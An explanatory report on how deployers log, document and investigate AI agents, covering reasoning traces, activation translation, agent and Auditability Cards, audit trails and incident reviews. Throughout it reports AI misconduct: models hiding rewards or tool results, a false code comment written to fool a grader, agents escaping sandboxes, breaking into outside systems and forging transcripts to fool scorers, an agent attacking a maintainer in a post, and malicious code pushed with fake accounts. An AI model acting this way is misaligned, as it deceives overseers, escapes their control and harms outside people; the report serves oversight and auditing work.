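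*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test closer to a conflict of interest. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave one. When its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers caution that this behaviour depended on the details of the prompt.

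Another kind of experiment tests whether the written reasoning affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* plants errors in a reasoning trace and observes what the model does next. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on the text. The paper finds that the trace's role varies with the difficulty of the task. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains small classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer that appears partway through a trace is temporary or final. This helps separate reasoning that changes the answer from text the model writes after it has settled on one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing such text for a long time.

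The same paper cites two studies from 2025 which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. A trace from a long investigation of a software fault may therefore be fairly informative. Rewording a short email takes little written reasoning, so its trace deserves less confidence.

Traces may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

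### Should deployers keep reasoning traces?

Experts disagree about whether reasoning belongs in an agent's log. Guidance from an international meeting of researchers, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that agent developers record this reasoning, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately exclude reasoning from their Agent Flight Recorder.

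The main reason to keep traces is that they can contain evidence found nowhere else. A plan that an agent considers and rejects produces no tool call, so the trace may be the only record of it. In the email example, suppose the agent remarked in its trace that the policy check looked only for digits, then wrote a second draft with the phone number spelled out in words. Together, the remark and the draft would be strong evidence that the agent had evaded the check. A trace with no such remark would prove much less, because the hint experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them.

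Traces were also the main evidence in the investigation of a serious incident in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on a message board the agents had used. METR had no access to the main model involved, so it couldn't repeat the runs or question the model. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time.

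One argument against keeping reasoning traces is that settling a dispute mostly requires knowing what the agent proposed, what the software allowed and what happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that traces vary between providers and model versions, so they don't provide a stable basis for comparison. Many deployers receive only a summary of the trace. In SWE-chat, only 11.5% of sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

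Their other objections are practical. Traces can expose private data and intellectual property, and some model providers may forbid customers to log them. In the email example, the trace might repeat every customer record the agent had read, including records that don't appear in the email.

An agent can also falsify its own trace. Henry reports METR's finding that the agents at OpenAI researched ways to forge, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A deployer that keeps traces therefore needs to store them where the agent has no write access.

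The Flight Recorder's design can partly address the privacy objection. It can encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key, so that a company can disclose one event without disclosing the rest. A deployer could store traces in the same way. A contractual ban is harder to get around, because the deployer would have to negotiate an exception or persuade the provider to keep the traces itself.

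A log that only has to show who did what can reasonably leave out the model's reasoning. A deployer that also wants to find out why its agent misbehaved has a stronger reason to keep it, because running the model again may produce different reasoning. The deployer should store the reasoning trace separately from the record of actions and label it as the model's own account, to avoid the confusion between the two that occurred in the reporting on Replit.

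### Translating a model's internal activity into text

Interpretability research offers a way to check the model's account against something the model didn't write. As a model processes text, it represents information in activations, long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool, called a natural language autoencoder, that translates activations into ordinary language. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

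1. The verbaliser receives an activation, *h*, and writes a description of it, *z*.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to work out the original activation. Its estimate is AR(*z*).

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

If a description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has less information and the loss tends to rise. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic says the descriptions were uninformative at first and improved along with the reconstructions.

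In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. A log would show the mismatch but not its cause. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. A second technique, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation. The translations referred to deception only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

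In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why. The translations suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would assess the work and intended the line to mislead the grader.

The main weakness of these translations is that the verbaliser often makes false claims about the text the model was reading, such as naming a document that the text never mentions. Its descriptions of general themes are more accurate than its specific details, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true. An investigator can check claims about the text against the original, but can't check claims about what the model believed or intended in this way. The researchers therefore use the translations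 to form hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

For these reasons, translated activations can't yet serve as a primary safeguard. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning may become less informative. Most deployers couldn't use such methods themselves, because they rent models over the internet and never receive the activations.

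Given the same model and the exact text it processed, the developer can recompute activations after a run, so an investigator doesn't necessarily have to save them during it. For the disputed email, the deployer would have to keep the full prompt and the model's version number, and the developer would have to keep that version of the model. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers no longer had access to the main model behind the break-in, so nobody there could recompute its activations.

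## Documenting the agent's design and its changes

A log of the disputed email might show that version 12 of the policy check allowed the second draft, but someone who has never seen version 12 couldn't tell whether it looked for phone numbers written out in words or only for digits. The log would list the tools the agent used, but not the others it could have used. It also wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the agent for leaks of customer data before deploying it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' log format includes fingerprints of the agent's software, but these only identify the version, so an investigator would still need a copy or description of that version to know what it did.

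Developers and deployers have to document what they built the agent from, what they allowed it to do, how they tested it and what they have changed since.

### From datasheets to agent cards

The first documents of this kind described datasets and models. Researchers proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018 and model cards in 2019. A datasheet explains where a dataset came from and how its creators collected it. A model card, according to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), sets out a model's intended use, known limitations and how well it performs for different groups of people. IBM's FactSheets and later system cards also documented the risks of deploying a system.

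Developers who are given a template may not fill it in. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a study of many model cards that found their quality varied widely and their sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

A complete model card would still leave out the email agent's tools and instructions. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no equivalent document for agents, so they designed an agent card with 33 fields for *The AI Agent Index*. The fields include the underlying model, what the agent can observe, which actions it can take, how someone can shut it down, and what outside testers found. They filled in cards for 67 agents available in 2024. About 70% had public documentation and 49% had public code, but developers had published results of internal safety tests for only 7.5%.

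Companies that run many agents want similar cards for their own use. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. One described thousands of agents appearing without clear accountability. The practitioners also wanted a card for each agent, like a nutrition label, with evidence that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs. An agent that inherits all of an employee's access rights would not meet that requirement. The card would also help staff tell the company's approved version of an agent from a colleague's unofficial experiment.

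Some researchers are trying to make cards readable by software. *AGENT-O* (2026) defines a formal vocabulary for describing healthcare agents' components, workflows, clinical use, evaluation and governance. With a shared vocabulary, a hospital could search its cards for every agent that uses a particular model, which is difficult when each card describes the model in free text.

### The Auditability Card

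Nian and colleagues propose a shorter document, the Auditability Card, about the records an agent leaves. Five of its six questions correspond to their dimensions of auditability, and the sixth is about what happens when the logs are missing or separated from the output they describe. The answers below are invented for the version of the email agent in which an assistant delegates the drafting to a sub-agent.

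| Question | What the developer should disclose | Answer for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which policy-relevant actions the system records | Database queries, drafts and sent emails, with full arguments and results, but not what an outside skill does on its publisher's servers |
| Phases | Which phases of a run the record covers | Blocked drafts, retries and approvals, but not the handover from the assistant to the sub-agent |
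| Policies | Which rules software can check from the record | Four of the company's five rules. The fifth requires a second employee's approval, and the log doesn't identify approvers |
| Attribution | How much of the chain of responsibility is available | The sub-agent that made each call and its session, but not the employee who started the task |
| Integrity | What protects the record from later changes | Signed, hash-chained entries, with a root published every hour |
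| Missing logs | What happens when logs are missing or detached | The mail provider's list shows which emails went out. Nothing would recover a blocked draft |

A customer who read this card before signing a contract would learn that the company couldn't prove it followed its own approval rule. The company would also learn this in time to add the missing field.

Nian and colleagues also filled in a partial card for Aegis, their program for intercepting tool calls. For the last question, they answered that Aegis has no built-in way to recover missing logs and depends on outside evidence. They kept the card short to make developers give definite answers, even unflattering ones. They suggest that researchers include the card in papers where they claim that an agent is safe or ready to deploy, and that skill marketplaces require provenance information before publishing a skill.

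The card covers only how well an outsider could reconstruct the agent's behaviour. An agent could have excellent answers to all six questions and still routinely disclose private data, so this card supplements an agent card rather than replacing it. The developer also writes the answers, and the proposal doesn't include a procedure for checking them.

### What developers publish about their agents

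The most detailed evidence on agent documentation comes from the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues. They started with 95 candidates and selected 30 that were general-purpose, publicly available, and either widely used or made by a prominent developer. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent using only public information, such as manuals, company policies and demonstrations, and didn't test how the agents behaved.

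Seven researchers each handled certain fields for all 30 agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. The developers then had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% of the companies replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on four agents.

The researchers left 227 of the 1,350 entries empty because they found no public information. Most of these were in the eight safety fields, which cover guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark results, schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents, 135 (56%) were empty. The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat-based agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

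An entry can be empty even if the developer withheld nothing. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, and some of the other 22 may not have had any. They also point out that a company may do safety work that it never publishes. But an unpublished test is little better than no test for people choosing an agent, because they can't find out what it covered.

Most of the published safety tests concerned models rather than agents. Staufer and colleagues credit ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with their own system cards. Elsewhere the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards, so the number depends on what counts. The Index's entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Opus 4.5. Under either count, at least 26 of the 30 agents had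 no system card of their own. The researchers warn that documenting only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

Users' access to records also varied. Ten agents provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business platforms, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A company might therefore discover only after buying one that it can't reconstruct how the agent produced a disputed email.

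Staufer and colleagues published the AI Agent Index in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. Its *Further Details* page still presents the same snapshot, dated 31 December 2025, and has a form for submitting corrections. Developers may have filled some of the gaps since that date. The figures also can't show a trend from the first edition, because the second used different selection criteria and substantially revised the fields.

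### What can change an agent's behaviour

An agent card can be out of date the day after publication, because several parts of an agent can change independently and different people control them. The table lists the main parts and a practical way to record changes to each.

| Part | Example of a change | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a new version under the same name | Request an exact version, and log which version answered |
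| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) | A manager adds a sentence about tone | Keep every version, with a signed entry naming the editor, the approver and the reason |
| Tools and skills | A skill's publisher releases an update | Fix the version, store a hash of its files, and require approval for updates |
| Permissions | An administrator gives the agent access to a second database | Record who granted the access, why, and when it expires |
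| Memory | The agent saves a note about a customer's preferences | Keep the text before and after each change, and the identifier of the run that made it |
| The agent's own code | The agent repairs a bug in one of its scripts | Store each version where the agent can't alter it, and have a person review the change |

Pinning a version means that the software loads a specific release instead of the latest one. This prevents unexpected updates unless the publisher replaces the files without changing the version number. Recording a hash of the approved files protects against such replacements, because the scaffold can block any files that don't match it.

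The signed entry and the approval document why someone made a change and whether they had permission, which can't be determined from the hash. Deployers often need both the hash and these records. If the hash of the system prompt changes without a matching entry, somebody has edited the prompt outside the normal procedure.

Skills need particular care because an agent may choose one during a run. Nian and colleagues suggest that each skill might carry a signature, a version number, a statement of the permissions it needs and an Auditability Card, though they say what the minimum set should be is an open research question. A scan before deployment could at least flag skills that have no signature or fixed version.

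### One record for changes and approvals

In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail that follows a language model from its training data to its everyday use. They argue that model cards are snapshots, often compiled by hand from internal notes. Engineering tools track versions closely but often don't record who approved a change and why.

One of their examples is an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt and settings were live at the time, and who approved them. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and email threads.

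In the proposed trail, software automatically writes entries for technical events. `DeploymentCompleted` marks the release of a version, and `ServingConfigChanged` records a change to settings such as the prompt template or the tool configuration. Staff write entries for decisions, of which there are three types:

- `Approval` authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model version.
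- `RiskWaiver` allows a departure from the usual controls, for a limited time or purpose.
- `Attestation` is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation is complete.

Each decision entry lists the person responsible, the reasons, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents. If the email company had released its agent before finishing its privacy tests, a `RiskWaiver` would show who accepted that risk and until when.

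All entries have the same core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and hashes that link each entry to the one before. An auditor can therefore search for one deployment and get a dated list of everything recorded about it. An industry could add stricter rules, such as requiring an `Approval` before any `DeploymentCompleted`.

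The trail can also span several companies without requiring them to share all their records. A skill's publisher could keep its full records private and publish only a signed reference to an entry, with the version number and a hash of the files. The email company could then check that the skill it runs matches the one in the publisher's records.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this is practical. It records training and use automatically, provides a command-line tool for entering approvals and waivers, and checks the hash chain. The library implements only part of the design, and they leave to future research how auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change developers' behaviour.

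Nian and colleagues object that the trail documents a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's run, because it has no event types for delegation, retries or most other steps an agent takes. This gap is serious for someone reconstructing the disputed email, but it matters less for someone trying to find out what changed between two emails, because the trail covers prompts and tool settings. A deployer could link the trail to the agent's activity log by putting the trail's deployment identifier in the log. The deployer would also have to add an event type for memory, which the paper doesn't list.

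### Why did the agent change on Tuesday?

Suppose the email agent starts adding customers' home addresses to its messages. The last normal email went out at 16:50 on Monday and the first unusual one at 09:20 on Tuesday. The company searches its records for changes between those times and finds three:

- **A prompt edit.** At 17:30 on Monday, a manager added an instruction to "be thorough" to the system prompt. A signed entry names her and the colleague who approved it.
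- **A silent model update.** The change record contains nothing about the model. The activity log shows that the agent requested the same model name on both days, but that a different version answered on Tuesday.
- **A new memory entry.** At 08:50 on Tuesday, the agent saved a note that customers like to have their details confirmed. The entry includes the identifier of the run that produced it.

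The timing doesn't show which change caused the unusual emails, because all three changes came before the first one was sent. If that email had gone out at 08:30, the company could have ruled out the memory entry. Ojewale and colleagues note that, in general, an audit trail establishes the order of events but not which one caused another.

To find the cause, the company can undo one change at a time. It takes 20 of Tuesday's requests and runs them again with the email tool disconnected, so that nothing reaches a customer. These are the invented results:

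| Configuration | Drafts containing a home address |
|---|---|
| Everything as on Tuesday | 15 of 20 |
| Monday's prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Monday's model version | 15 of 20 |
| Without the new memory entry | 1 of 20 |

The memory entry is the main cause. The difference between 14 and 15 means little, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. For the same reason, the company has to test more than one request. It can now use the run identifier to find out how the entry arose. Perhaps one customer asked the agent to confirm her address, and the agent saved this as a general preference. The company would then have to work out why the agent could save such an entry without review.

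In real cases, changes may interact. The note might affect only the new model version, so that undoing either change would solve the problem and neither would be the cause on its own. Three changes give eight combinations to test, and ten give 1,024. The change record makes testing feasible by keeping the list of candidate changes short.

The method also depends on the provider. If the provider doesn't report which version answered, the company's records won't show an unannounced update, and if the provider has withdrawn Monday's version, the company can't test it. The company can partly compensate by giving the agent the same test requests every day and recording the results. A sudden shift in the results with no matching entry in the change record would suggest that something outside the company had changed. Ojewale and colleagues' trail includes recurring checks of this kind.

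### Agents that edit their own instructions

Some agents can change the files that govern them. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, stores much of an agent's design in ordinary text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values, and Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent reads it at the start of every session. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to update it. The Bau Lab page also describes agents that install tools they need and fix bugs they encounter.

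A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard such an agent can be to investigate. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Its anonymous operator came forward several days later, denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and released a copy of the agent's SOUL.md. Shambaugh reproduced and analysed the file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

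The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It also contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", which might help explain the attack. The operator didn't know when those lines had been added or changed and, in a statement quoted on Hacker News, couldn't identify which model had added or changed some of them. The operator assumed that the configuration had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator had rotated between several models. By the operator's account, no single provider could see everything the agent did.

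The file did include an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes. This is a weak safeguard because it relies on the agent to report its own edits and on the user to remember them.

Shambaugh had to infer the file's history from its style. Lines with spelling mistakes seemed to come from a person, while others read like a model's writing. He could see what had changed by comparing the file with OpenClaw's default version, but he could not tell who had made each change. His only records of the agent's activity were its public actions on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code. They showed 59 hours of continuous activity, including the code submission, the attack and a later apology. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the post without instruction, 20% that the operator had directed it, and 5% that there was no agent.

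These possibilities imply different degrees of responsibility. An operator who wrote combative instructions can be blamed for that choice, while one who let the file drift was careless. A version history would have shown when each line appeared and which program or account saved it. But the operator would have kept that history too, and Shambaugh points out that even the published SOUL.md may be invented. He could have relied on the history only if an outsider had held hashes of the file from before the dispute.

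Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) shows that such edits can be recorded. It covers three autonomous agents over 22 days in February 2026, and counts 707 edits to their text files over 335 sessions and 71 writes to their MEMORY.md files. That is an average of about 11 edits per agent per day. One person could review that many for a few agents, but a company could not do so for thousands of agents.

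A deployer could require a person's approval for changes to the agent's core instructions, permissions and code, but record routine memory notes without approval. The scaffold could also hash every instruction file as it loads and record the hashes in the session log. An investigator with stored versions of the files would then know which instructions the agent had when it acted, even if the agent later rewrote them.

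### Selective and outdated documents

It is reasonable to doubt that documentation is worth much. Developers choose what to publish, and the Index suggests that they favour what makes a product look good. Staufer and colleagues found published capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents, often without comparable information about safety, and describe this as a weaker form of "safety-washing". HubSpot's documents for its Breeze agents, for example, mention a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system, but give no method or results. A document written at an agent's launch will also soon be out of date if the agent's prompt changes weekly and its memory changes daily.

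Software can generate part of the documentation from the agent's current configuration. Nian and colleagues propose that agent frameworks produce a partial Auditability Card this way, listing which phases the software logs and how it protects the log entries. Frameworks could add the model version, available tools, permissions and hash of the system prompt in the same way. The deployer could produce a new card whenever one of these changed and store the card's hash with the log of each run. An auditor investigating the disputed email could then retrieve the card that applied at 14:07 that day rather than the one on the company's website.

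Generating the card automatically also makes selective disclosure harder, because a program that lists every connected tool will include an embarrassing one that a person could leave out, unless someone tampers with the program. Software could also compare the permissions an agent has with those it has used. If the email agent had access to customers' phone numbers for six months and never needed them, the card would show this unnecessary risk before a phone number ended up in an email.

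However, a configuration records what the software is supposed to do, so SWE-agent's settings wouldn't have shown that it dropped rejected tool calls from its records. People still have to document the agent's intended purpose, its known weaknesses and the reasons for decisions, because a configuration doesn't contain them.

Test results are the hardest part to keep up to date. If the company tested its email agent in January, changed the prompt in February and added a skill in March, the January results would describe an earlier version of the agent. A card should therefore give the date of each test and the hash of the configuration tested, so that a reader can check whether it matches the agent now running. The company can't practically repeat every test after every memory note, so it also has to decide in advance which changes require new tests, and the card should state that rule.

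## Reading the record: reviewers, software and incident investigations

Even a complete log with up-to-date documentation is of little use until someone finds the relevant part and understands it. The median programming session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study had 59 actions, and a company may run thousands of sessions. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators went through 170 failed agent runs step by step and needed 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, though most of the runs had fewer than 59 steps. At that pace, one person would need about nine working weeks to read 1,000 sessions.

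Companies therefore have people read a small part of the record, have software read all of it, or combine the two.

### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Much of the displayed text is the agent's own account of its work.

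In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in to correct it. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In another task, one participant believed a trace that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

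The participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants judged whether an answer the agent had already produced was correct.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | The answer, with links to supporting screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
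| Specification | The requirements the answer has to meet, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' comments support the same conclusion. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart of the disputed email's run would show a query, a draft, a policy check, an approval and a sent message in a sensible order, but not the phone number, which is in the text of the draft.

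For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

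When participants caught an error, the new interface reduced the average time from 271 to 230 seconds. When they missed one, it raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study was too small to measure these effects precisely. One possible reason for the misplaced confidence is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even if the agent was wrong. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, so software that generated them might do worse.

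A company choosing a review tool would learn more by planting known errors in old runs and counting how many its staff find with each tool than by asking staff how confident they feel. Choosing by confidence could easily lead it to pick a bad tool.

### Spot checks

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use programming agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers configured the agent before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, so they took shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this efficient rather than perfect oversight. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise it as spot checks and heuristic judgement.

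Relying on tests is sensible if the developer runs them or sees their output. The agent's own report is not enough, since agents sometimes report passing tests they never ran. Code can also pass every test and still be broken.

The interviews collected developers' own accounts of what they did rather than observations of their work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more difficulty.

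Random spot checks are also poor at finding rare problems. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 email runs disclosed private data and a reviewer reads 20 runs chosen at random. The sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of the five. If the reviewer misses nearly half of the errors, as participants in the interface study did, the chance of finding one falls to about 5%.

The company can improve these odds by choosing which runs to read. If the log had separate fields for policy checks and drafts, the company could find every run in which the agent rewrote a blocked message, including the one that produced the disputed email.

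### Software that locates failures

AgentRx, the program that Barke and colleagues built, takes a failed run and tries to identify the first error from which the agent didn't recover. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the log into a common format, so that it can handle different agents.
2. It uses a language model to write rules that a correct run should satisfy, based on the tool definitions, the company's policy if there is one, and what has happened in the run so far. For example, if a shop's agent tells a customer that there are 11 kinds of T-shirt, the number should match the list that the product database returned.
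3. It checks each step against the rules that apply and records any violations with the evidence.
4. A language model reads the run and the violations, then names the decisive step and the type of failure.

The table compares AgentRx, which uses GPT-5, with GPT-5 given the same run without the added evidence. An answer counts as correct only if it names the exact step the human annotators chose.

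| Type of run | Median number of steps | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 30% | 43% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80% | 83% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 | 52% | 62% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but that figure is relative to an adapted version of a method from 2025. AgentRx's advantage over GPT-5 alone is 2 to 13 percentage points, even when using the best of several AgentRx configurations for each type of run. A stronger argument for software is its low cost, about $0.18 per run in the cheaper configuration.

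Longer runs make the task harder. The web and file runs contained nearly seven failures each on average, so the software had to separate the failure that mattered from those the agent recovered from. In the cloud-service runs, the software had few steps to choose from.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which presents a similar program called AgentScope, found that using GPT-5.1 did not consistently improve accuracy. Many of its answers named a later step in the same chain of errors, such as failing to check a result or submitting the wrong answer. Some runs also had several plausible points of failure. Newer models may score higher, but they can't remove this ambiguity. In the email case, one reviewer could reasonably name the skill's overly broad query, and another the approval that let the phone number through.

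These programs also start with runs already known to have failed. The run that sent the disputed email ended normally, so nobody would have submitted it for diagnosis before the complaint.

### How model reviewers go wrong

Language models that review logs make some predictable errors, such as mistaking a consequence of a failure for its cause. In a run that Barke and colleagues examined, the agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on the missing file. AgentRx, which reviewed the log, attributed the failure to a content filter that intervened later, at step 51.

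A reviewer may also miss an entire type of failure. In a third of the failed retail runs, the agent lacked information it needed from the user. Neither of two versions of the reviewer correctly identified any of these failures. Someone relying on the reviewer to assign responsibility would overlook cases in which the request itself was the problem.

Model reviewers can be lenient as well. The model that checked agents' claims for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sided with the agent in 37 of its 44 disagreements with the researchers. It came from the same model family as most of the agents, and other research has found that models can favour text from their own family. The researchers planned to repeat the work with an unrelated model but didn't, so the cause of the leniency is unclear.

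A deployer can reduce these risks by giving the reviewing model specific errors to look for, which greatly improved Yang and colleagues' detector for false work reports. It should also have people label a sample of runs and compare the model's verdicts with theirs. Whether the model is more lenient or stricter than people matters as much as how often they disagree, because a lenient model will make every agent look better than it is.

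### The order of an investigation

When something has gone wrong, investigators need to do more than find a suspicious step. For the disputed email, the work would proceed in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. The company suspends automatic deletion, copies the logs, prompts and instruction files, and stores hashes of the copies with an outsider.
2. Reconstruct the run. Investigators put the query, both drafts, the approval and the sending in order, and mark anything missing.
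3. Check the run against the rules that applied at the time, not the current ones.
4. Test possible causes by replaying the run with one thing changed.
5. Decide which person or organisation is responsible for each cause.

Two analyses from autumn 2026 show how difficult these steps can be. Both concern cybersecurity exercises in which a model, with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, has to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

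In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines a separate case that occurred at the institute. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic's first search for relevant records missed some of them. It covered about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million with signs of internet access and a Claude model to review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.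 If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it could not have found the January incident.

AISI's search was much smaller. According to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026), AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity on 28 July. It reviewed 122 runs of several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 alone.

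The three transcripts that Anthropic reconstructed in detail each contain about 1,300 to 2,100 actions. The January transcript shows why logs should include failed actions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and the model tried seven more times. A log of only successful actions would have omitted these attempts and shown only that the model lost its target and attacked someone else.

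None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, so Anthropic had to judge the models by what they should have inferred. AISI had deliberately provided internet access in its test, so a logged connection to an outside website broke no rule there, though the same entry could be a warning sign in Anthropic's exercises.

### What replays can establish

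In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the company's first account of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. By September, the company had concluded that it should not have relied on the models' statements alone.

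The investigators changed their view after reading the models' reasoning more thoroughly, replaying parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. For each replay, they cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue many times. If an edit changes how often the model attacks, the edited information probably influenced the decision.

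The method worked well for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. This table shows how often the model accessed the company's systems in the replays, including cases where it only read pages or data.

| What the investigators added | Replays with access to the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
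| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while information about permission made a large one. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model knew its target was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. Clearer instructions might have prevented this incident.

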